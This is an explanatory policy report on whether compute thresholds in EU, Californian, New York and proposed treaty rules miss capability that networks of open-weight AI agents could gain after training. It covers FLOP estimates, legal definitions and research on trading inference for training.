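# Do compute thresholds miss capability that emerges from networks of open-weight agents?

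## Compute thresholds, open-weight models and agent networks

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty, or a legal presumption of risk, applies to an AI model. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted one based on the computation used to train a model. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and the two American thresholds are 10²⁶ (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). These thresholds suit cases where capability comes from one very large training run at one company. Some researchers and forecasters worry about networks in which thousands of copies of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, run on machines in many places and divide up a task. Running such a network involves no new training, so it adds nothing to the computation that the thresholds count. It is an open question whether such a network could reach dangerous capability,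 meaning the ability to give substantial help with large-scale harm such as serious cyberattacks or biological weapons, while every model in it stays below the threshold.

### Counting operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on real numbers. FLOP counts the total operations performed, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or cluster can work. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an NVIDIA A100 running at 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, it would need about a thousand years to reach the EU threshold. In practice it would take two or three times as long, because large training runs achieve around 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

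Regulators can set limits in total FLOP or in FLOP per second. Four of the treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban training runs above a given total of FLOP. Two of those four would also ban hardware above a given speed, 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in one and 10²⁰ in the other.

Two rules of thumb give the cost of training a model and of running it. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that determine how it turns input into output. Text passes through in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter for this forward pass. During training a backward pass follows, to work out how each parameter should change. It costs about twice as much, because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, the computer must find gradients for the weights and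 for the inputs as well. Two plus four is six:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a small example from the European Commission's guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a downloadable model from 2024, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to JAX's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*. The same calculation gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still under the threshold.

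Inference, which means running the finished model to produce output, needs only the forward pass:

inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so both the inference and training formulas count only active parameters. Llama 3 70B uses all of its parameters every time, so a token takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP and a thousand-token answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴, which is under half a second of work for the A100 at peak speed. If ten thousand copies each process a million tokens, they use 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. That is about one part in 4,500 of the compute used for training, and none of it counts towards the model's training total.

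Both formulas leave out attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, compared the simple formula with a detailed count for the training of Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed count gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6 percent. The gap widens as texts get longer, and agents often process very long ones, so the inference figure for agents is better treated as a minimum.

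### Why legislators chose training compute

A developer can work out training compute before the model exists, because the plan specifies the model's size and the amount of data. Companies make this estimate anyway because the run is expensive. They can't test capability until they have a model to test. A rule based on training compute can therefore impose duties before release, and even during training, when secure storage of the weights already matters.

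Training compute also correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between this compute and a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is loose, and they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They still defend the threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, with capability tests then used to decide what happens next. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes much the same view of what thresholds are for.

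Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in the matter, disputes the correlation between compute and capability. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) points to small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which beats Falcon with 180 billion. The example is sound, but it compares models built with different methods and data. Heim and Koessler make the narrower claim that a developer who keeps the method fixed and cuts the compute will get a weaker model. Both claims can be true, and together they imply that any fixed threshold will let through more capable models as methods improve.

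In December 2026, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, relayed a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that pushed the frontier forward, and he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, noted that "most" leaves room for the company's strongest models to have used more. Even so, the American threshold evidently does not separate frontier models from the rest. The loss figures are also incomplete, because loss after pretraining, the first stage, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) observes in *Measuring model capabilities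 for pacing the frontier*.

The last reason is that large training runs need conspicuous hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Facilities on this scale can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and their builders need permits and a power supply. Chip owners can also refuse to let someone use their chips. Because cost rises with compute, a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for 10²⁶, in 2024 prices.

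These physical arguments are about training. They apply to inference only when it happens in large data centres, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes the exception in a footnote: once a developer publishes a model's weights, many individuals can run it independently, so wide use takes a lot of computing power in total, but no single owner needs a large amount.

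### From open weights to agent networks

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer may keep the training data and code private. Publication is hard to reverse because deleting the original file does not delete the copies.

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can act over many steps. In a programming task, for example, the model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The software that supplies the tools, memory, instructions and checks is called the scaffold, and the model inside it is the base model. Better results can come from a better base model, more inference or a better scaffold.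 Improvements from more inference or a better scaffold are called non-model gains.

Lawyers would place the scaffold outside the model. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything around them, including calls to other models, though they note that there is no commonly accepted distinction. By their definitions, a team of agents is a system. Training compute is attributed to a model's parameters, which nothing in the team changes.

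Agents can work in teams, often with an orchestrator, either an agent or a plain program, that splits the task and assigns the parts. Some teams also have a verifier, a test that reliably distinguishes correct results from wrong ones, such as a program's test suite. Here, an agent network is a large team of this kind, built on open-weight models and running on machines at many sites. It resembles volunteer computing, in which people lend their machines to a large calculation over the internet, except that the machines' owners need not be volunteers or even know one another.

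Discussions of inference often run together three quite different arrangements:

- One model thinks longer. It writes out pages of intermediate reasoning before it answers, or drafts many answers and picks one.
- One operator runs many agents in a data centre, with fast links between the chips and a single owner or landlord whom a regulator could question.
- Many agents run on machines at many sites, with ordinary internet connections between them and possibly many owners.

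*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that extra inference can greatly change the risk from a model in a way that current thresholds do not capture. It lists step-by-step reasoning, choosing the best of several samples, and looking up information, all of which add inference without adding training compute. The warning is good evidence of a gap in the thresholds, but it provides little evidence about networks in particular, because a single model on a single machine can use all of these techniques.

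Location makes the difference for rules about hardware. An H100 runs at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so ten thousand of them in one hall reach 10¹⁹, the stricter of the two speed limits mentioned above. Put the same chips in ten thousand buildings and each site has 10¹⁵. A limit that applies cluster by cluster would no longer touch any of them, although the total is the same. (Whether chips so far apart can still do the same work is a separate matter, and a difficult one.)

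### What it would mean for capability to emerge

Researchers in this field already disagreed about the meaning of "emergence" before anyone applied the term to networks. Some used it for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Critics replied that the suddenness comes partly from all-or-nothing scoring, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* records the counterargument that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that count in the real world. Both sides can be right, because a modest improvement in each step of a task can look like a new ability when only the finished task is scored. If a task takes twenty steps in a row and an agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it finishes about 12 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it finishes about 82 percent.

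For a network, the claim that capability emerges can mean any of three things.

The strongest form of emergence is a new ability, where the network does something that no single member can do, however often it tries. This might happen if a task needs more knowledge or working memory than one agent can hold, and the members can combine what they hold.

A weaker claim is that networks are more reliable, succeeding most of the time where one agent succeeds occasionally. Suppose an agent solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred and a verifier can recognise the solution. Three hundred independent attempts will then contain at least one success about 95 percent of the time, although repetition does not help if the agent's chance of success is zero. The 95 percent figure also depends on the attempts being independent, and copies of one base model tend to make the same mistakes. The effective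 team size, meaning the number of independent agents that would supply as much evidence, may therefore be far smaller than the number of copies.

The weakest claim is that a network does what one agent already does, only faster and more often. This can still be serious, because a thousand competent intrusions in a day are worse than one, even though the network adds no skill.

Erben and colleagues' method for counting compute does not add up the training compute of models that work together, partly because they argue that ensembles typically show no emergent capabilities beyond those of their members. They mean ensembles that send a question to the most suitable model or filter several models' answers for quality. Their claim is close to true by construction for these ensembles, since the final answer always comes from one member. It is much less certain for agents that divide a task, check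 one another's work and build on partial results. The claim also doesn't rule out gains in reliability, and Erben and colleagues accept that an ensemble can perform better than any of its members.

Whether compute thresholds miss something, and how to remedy it, therefore depends on whether the network adds volume, reliability or a new ability. If the network only does more of what one agent can already do, a regulator would find the ability by testing a single agent thoroughly. The same tests would also find an ability that the network makes more reliable, provided the testers allow enough attempts and don't treat a one percent success rate as failure. Only a new ability would escape every test of a single agent, and finding it would require building the network and testing it as a whole.

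## What the rules count and what they leave out

No compute threshold now in force counts the inference people run on a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging, non-statutory code of practice, and finds that all three tie their duties to training compute alone. The state laws in California and New York, which that comparison does not cover, work the same way. The laws differ on who bears a duty when someone modifies a model and on whether a regulator can act on a model below the threshold, and both differences matter for networks.

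### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act defines this, in a ​passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, as a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and could cause widespread harm, for example to public health or security. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to July 2026.

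The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, count toward this total the compute used for any work meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and generating synthetic training data. Inference therefore counts when a model generates text to train another model, but not when people use the finished model.

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will, which can be before training ends. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents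 and keep the model secure. Someone who downloads the model and runs a thousand copies has none of these duties.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission's *Recital 111* says this power is meant for models below the threshold whose capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, include the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its registered users.

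The criteria include autonomy and tool use, so the Commission could cite what a model does inside a scaffold, or even inside a team of agents, as a reason to designate it. But the Commission cannot designate a network under the Act, and the duties would still fall on the model's developer. Counting registered users also works badly for open weights, because people can download the files without registering.

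Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology changes, for example when algorithms improve. This clearly allows the Commission to change the number, but it is less clear whether the Commission could count a different kind of computation, such as inference.

Developers of models below the systemic-risk level have lighter duties on documentation, transparency and copyright. These duties start at about 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, according to a compliance briefing by Tech Jacks Solutions. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of them, mainly the documentation duties. They lose the exemption if the model has systemic risk or if the licence is not really free. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a licence that restricts services with more than a certain number of users.

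The same guidelines cover downstream modification, where one company changes another company's model. The modifying company becomes the provider of a new model only if the change uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so even a very elaborate one brings a company no closer to that limit.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in effect since January 2026, apart from some provisions that start in 2027, according to the National Law Review. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes afterwards.

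Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer and must publish a short transparency report when releasing it. Only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. A smaller company that publishes the weights of a frontier model would not have these additional duties, although its model could be just as useful to a network of agents.

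Releasing weights clearly counts as deployment under California's statute, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Building a scaffold is one way of combining a model with other software. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination if the model did not materially contribute. In an agent network the model chooses the actions, so its contribution would be hard to deny. California therefore takes scaffolds into account when it defines harm, but not when it decides which models to cover.

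The definition of harm also leaves out damage spread across many small incidents. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A network that carried out thousands of small intrusions might never cause an incident of that size, even if the total damage exceeded $1 billion.

The legislators knew that the threshold would miss some models. They wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. The statute also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Two of the criteria for these updates are that outsiders should be able to verify whether a developer is covered, and that developers should be able to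 tell before they start training. Any rule based on how people later use a model would have difficulty meeting the second criterion.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold in almost the same words. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

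The New York act places its duties on frontier developers, so the owners of a thousand linked machines would have none unless they had also trained the model. Two phrases in the act might seem to cover networks, but they don't change who has the duties. The act applies to frontier models "operating" even partly in the state, and its definition of a person includes a group of people acting in concert, which could describe the owners.

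In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress may override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would preempt them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

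### Rules about clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, had thresholds for models and hardware. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* explains that, under section 4.2(a), the Secretary of Commerce had to require detailed reports from developers. The threshold for models was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those that use biological sequence data, as Cohere notes.

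The hardware threshold applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips. Owners had to report the cluster whether they used it for training or inference, so the rule could have revealed a very large team of agents running in one data centre. A network spread over many sites would not have counted, however large it was.

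*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much broader definition. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. The agreement would define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of linked AI chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Chips would count as linked if they are in the same place, have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or are "networked to perform workloads together".

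That last phrase sets no condition on distance or connection speed. Read literally, it covers a network of agents on home internet connections if the agents share a task and their machines together exceed the limit. No other rule described here would count a scattered network as hardware.

Each government would have to find the covered clusters in its territory, move them into declared facilities or put their existing sites under monitoring, and update a register at least every 90 days. Smaller sets of chips could stay outside monitored facilities, as long as nobody networked them into a covered cluster.

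Scher and colleagues wrote the definition mainly to stop people from splitting up a forbidden training run. They propose banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring it above 10²². Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Their rules for inference are more lenient. They accept that people will keep using weights that are already public, because preventing it is not feasible, but they limit later training of those models to 10²³ FLOP. Owners of monitored chips could still run older models. An agent network built on a published model could therefore be legal under the agreement, provided its hardware was in a declared facility.

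Finding the hardware would be the hard part. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate data centres with 100,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty with those that have fewer than 100. An agent network might have only one or two chips at each site.

### Where the open-weight models of 2026 fall

Whether the thresholds apply to the models a network would use depends on how much compute went into training them. Developers rarely publish this figure, and no one appears to have published estimates for the leading open-weight models of 2026. The table below combines estimates for slightly older models, cited by Scher and colleagues, with rough calculations based on 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

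| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? | Basis and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Size and token count are public, so the error is probably small |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | No | No | As above, plus an estimate for reinforcement learning |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Published estimate |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 7 × 10²⁴ or more | Probably not | No | Token count comes from GLM-5; 45 percent more training would cross 10²⁵ |
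| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ | Unclear | Very unlikely | Total size known; active share and token count assumed |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ | Unclear | Very unlikely | Total size known; active share and token count assumed |
| Mistral's large models | No estimate | Unclear | Unclear | Mistral does not usually publish token counts |

The GLM estimate is the firmest of those for 2026. TechRounder's *An In-Depth Comparative Analysis of GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5, and Kimi K2.5* gives 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, which has about 40 billion active parameters. Multiplying the two figures together, then by six, gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GLM-5.2 is the same size as GLM-5 and probably builds on it, so its total should be at least this high.

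For the other two models, gmagazine, a technology site, reports total sizes of 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Similar models use around 3 to 6 percent of their parameters for each token, which suggests 48 to 96 billion active parameters for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 divides most of its parameters into 896 blocks, called experts, and uses 16 of them at a time. That implies at least 50 billion active parameters, and the table uses 100 billion as the upper limit. The estimates for both models assume 15 to 40 trillion training tokens.

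Reinforcement learning adds an unknown amount of compute to these totals. Knowing what a developer spent on it would help only a little. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at between 5 and 20 percent of peak speed during this stage, so the same spending could buy amounts of compute that differ by a factor of four.

Even so, 10²⁶ operations looks very hard to reach. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens, roughly six times what Zhipu AI used for GLM-5. Yet according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Kimi K3 scored 57 on a broad index of capability in July 2026, while the best closed models scored 60 and 59. If the estimate is roughly right, a model within three points of the frontier was exempt from the American laws and may have been exempt from the EU's systemic-risk duties too.

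Newer models have since appeared. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent Hy4 lead the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *大規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(>150B)*, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. The table omits all four because there is too little public information about them.

For models near the EU threshold, the licence also matters, because the open-source exemption depends on it. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 all have the permissive MIT licence or a modified version of it, according to DeepInfra's *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro vs GLM-5.2* (2026). Park's *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* describes a later split, with free licences for smaller models and licences that depend on the user's revenue for the largest. Models with revenue-based licences would probably not qualify for the exemption.

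### Three networks

Suppose a developer publishes a new open-weight model whose training took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a stranger then runs ten thousand copies of it as a network. In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission and assess the model's risks, and a careful developer would include tests of the model working in teams. In California and New York, the developer has no duties because the training took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If it had taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, both states' laws would apply too. The stranger has no duties under the threshold rules in either case.

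Now suppose the network uses ten models, each trained with a total of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their combined compute would exceed the EU threshold, but the presumption applies to each model separately. The Commission could designate one of the models if it had evidence of what that model could do. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold. Unless the Commission designates a model, nobody has a systemic-risk duty when the developers publish the models or when someone connects them.

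The most complicated case is a network built on a modified model. Other companies already fine-tune the largest open-weight models. Applied Compute's *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* describes training a coding agent from Kimi K3 in less than a day. To become a provider under the EU guidelines, a company would need to use more than a third of Kimi K3's original training compute, or at least 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the estimate above. A thousand H100s running for a full day at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fortieth of that amount.

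California's wording leaves some doubt about fine-tuning. A model's compute total includes the original training run, so a slightly modified frontier model seems to remain a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. The more natural reading is that a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model does not qualify as a frontier developer. New York copied the wording, so the same doubt applies there.

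Distillation creates a bigger gap. It means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters is trained on 5 trillion tokens generated by a teacher with 100 billion active parameters. Training the student takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating the tokens takes another 10²⁴. Even if both count toward the EU threshold, the total is about a fifth of it. The teacher's training may have taken about ten times that total, but it is not clear that any of the laws would count it toward the student's compute.

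New York considered a remedy in an earlier State Senate text of the bill, which also counted any model that a developer made by distilling a frontier model. Its definition of distillation covered training on a larger model's outputs alone, as long as the resulting model had similar or equivalent capabilities. The amended act has no such clause.

In all three cases the rules take effect when someone trains or publishes a model. That is a sensible time to require tests, because the developer of an open-weight model loses control of it on release and may not know afterwards that a network exists. California's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, and a developer whose model runs on other people's machines might learn of an incident only from the news.

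### Ten thousand agents

A worked example shows how small a network's computation can be next to these thresholds. Take 10,000 agents running a model with 37 billion active parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, and let each agent write 50 tokens a second without pause. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the rate is:

10,000 × 50 × 2 × 37 billion ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Over a year this comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a legislator kept the EU figure of 10²⁵ FLOP but applied it to the compute a network uses to generate tokens, the network could generate about 43 billion tokens a day for more than eight years before reaching it. Reaching the American figure would take more than eighty years.

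Reading adds to the total, because the model also processes every token of its input. Agents read many files, web pages and messages from one another. If each agent read nine new tokens for every one it wrote, the yearly total would be ten times higher, and the network would cross 10²⁵ in about ten months. The true ratio varies from task to task, and software can store and reuse the results for text it has already processed. The effect of an inference threshold would therefore depend heavily on how the rule treated input.

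The result for the same network is quite different under the rules about hardware. Its rate of 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second is about 1/2,700 of the cluster threshold in the revoked executive order. Reaching that rate would take 37 H100s at peak speed, and more in a real system. The network would therefore exceed the limit of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose, but a government would have to find it to enforce the limit.

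An inference threshold low enough to cover this network would also cover a popular chat service that produced a trillion tokens a day with the same model, because the service would do about 23 times as much computation as the ten thousand agents. Partly for this reason, researchers such as Ansari look at monitoring and verifying how people use models, as well as at total computation. A limit on total computation also requires someone to be responsible for the total, and in a network with many owners, each machine may contribute only a tiny share.

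## Three answers to the question

No law counts inference compute, so the size of the gap depends on how much capability people can add to a model after training. Writers on compute thresholds give three broad answers. Some think the added capability is large and growing, so thresholds already miss dangerous capability. Others think the base model limits what any scaffold or team of agents can do, which would keep training compute useful as an early signal. A third group thinks training compute was always a weak proxy for risk, and that agent networks are one of several cases where it falls short. Most of these writers were considering single models or commercial agents, so some of their arguments apply better than others to networks of open-weight agents.

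### Capability added after training

Companies and regulators mostly look for dangerous capabilities by testing a model before its release. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call this model-level governance. It works well if training compute and data largely determine what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues argue that this is becoming less true because more of the progress now comes from non-model gains. These cost far less than pretraining, so many more people can produce them. A developer can't try everything those people will try, so testing before release will miss some capabilities even when the developer is careful.

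They call the improvement from spending more computation on each task "inference gain". An early example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which has a neural network that suggests moves and can search ahead by consulting that network thousands of times. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives its estimated rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Go's exact rules make searching ahead reliable, and most tasks lack such rules. But Goemans and colleagues find similar effects in language models. Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it repeatedly combined its own candidate answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

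Systems gain comes from a better scaffold, a team of agents or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Most such systems do not advance the frontier, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, but a few do. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. A good scaffold is also easy to copy once its design is public. The gains from an agent network would mostly be systems gain, combined with inference gain.

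Asset gain requires something the developer does not have, such as classified data, specialised hardware or government expertise. The gain could be very large. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. But few people hold such assets, so asset gain matters more for governments than for a network of strangers.

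Goemans and colleagues also expect "diffusion effects" as AI spreads, including a collective capability that nobody could predict from the model alone. Their examples are a flaw that appears everywhere because everyone uses the same model, and failures that cascade through financial markets. Both involve many agents failing together, which is a good reason to worry about large numbers of agents but isn't evidence that a network can do harder tasks than its members.

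In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) try to supply that missing step. They too work at Google DeepMind, and the two papers share an author, Sébastien Krier. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can do any task humans routinely do. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that this ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

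The argument starts from the uneven skills of models, which may solve a doctoral-level problem and then fail an easy one. Agents differ further because developers give them different tools and scaffolds, and a scaffold designed for one field can make an agent worse at others. An orchestrator can send each part of a task to the agent that does it best. Common standards for connecting agents, such as the Agent2Agent protocol, help agents find and use one another's skills. Using specialists can also save money, because the largest models are expensive and a cheap specialist is often good enough. If all of this holds, the range of tasks a network can do may keep growing without anyone training a larger model.

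Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to find trends, and an orchestrator writes the summary. They conclude that the group has a capability no member has. But these agents differ mainly in their tools, and a single agent with all the tools could probably write the report. The hypothesis is more persuasive when giving one agent more tools would not help, such as when a task involves more text than one agent can handle at once.

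Tomašev and colleagues also explain why nobody might notice such a capability emerging. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network's abilities could grow slowly as agents join, or jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator. They suggest watching for tasks that a network routinely completes and no member can complete alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They are describing a future network, and some of their evidence about single agents is already out of date. They report that most models could not yet complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but newer models far exceed that limit. Stronger agents make a network more capable, but they can also do more on their own, so fewer tasks require a network.

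*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge dissertation, describes five trends that reinforce one another: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised processes and open weights. For instance, small models are easier to hide from compute-based rules, especially if people train them on scattered machines. An agent network built on open weights could combine most of these trends.

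### Trading training for inference

People who think thresholds miss a lot of capability usually rely on estimates of how much training a given amount of inference can replace. These estimates need a baseline. Developers often increase the number of training tokens in proportion to the number of parameters, because this gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Training compute then grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the cost of producing one token grows only with the number of parameters:

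inference FLOP per token ∝ √(training FLOP)

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos put the baseline inference compute for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at about 10¹¹ FLOP. A user who uses 10¹⁴ FLOP on long reasoning or many drafts is three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above that baseline. They estimate that two or three extra orders of magnitude of inference can replace about two of training. Beyond that, performance usually stops improving, except in mathematics and programming, where five or six extra orders can replace three or four. Pistillo and Villalobos would count the extra inference towards the threshold, which would give the model in this example an adjusted total of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold.

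Ord estimates that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference. This thousandfold gain is within his estimated range, since 10,000 times more inference is four tenfold increases, equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times more training.

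These estimates are less independent than they look, because both rely on a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. Villalobos also co-wrote the paper on legal loopholes. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes the study's rule of thumb that each technique saves around one order of magnitude, along with a warning that techniques and fields vary too much for precise figures.

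*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checked the trade-off between training and inference against newer benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict training thresholds. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, one group of models needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent. Models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The paper estimates that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, a factor of 25, although these two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. Counting tokens also tends to overstate the extra computation required, because models with less training are usually smaller and need less computation per token.

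| Source | Training compute replaced | Extra inference needed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, quoting the 2023 study | About 10 times, per technique | 10 to 100 times | Varies by technique and field |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | About 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times | Performance usually levels off after this |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and programming | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | None given |
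| Ord | 3 to 10 times | 10 times | Often levels off after a few orders of magnitude |
| Ruiloba Portilla | 10 times | 14 to 25 times | Levels off in every release period studied |

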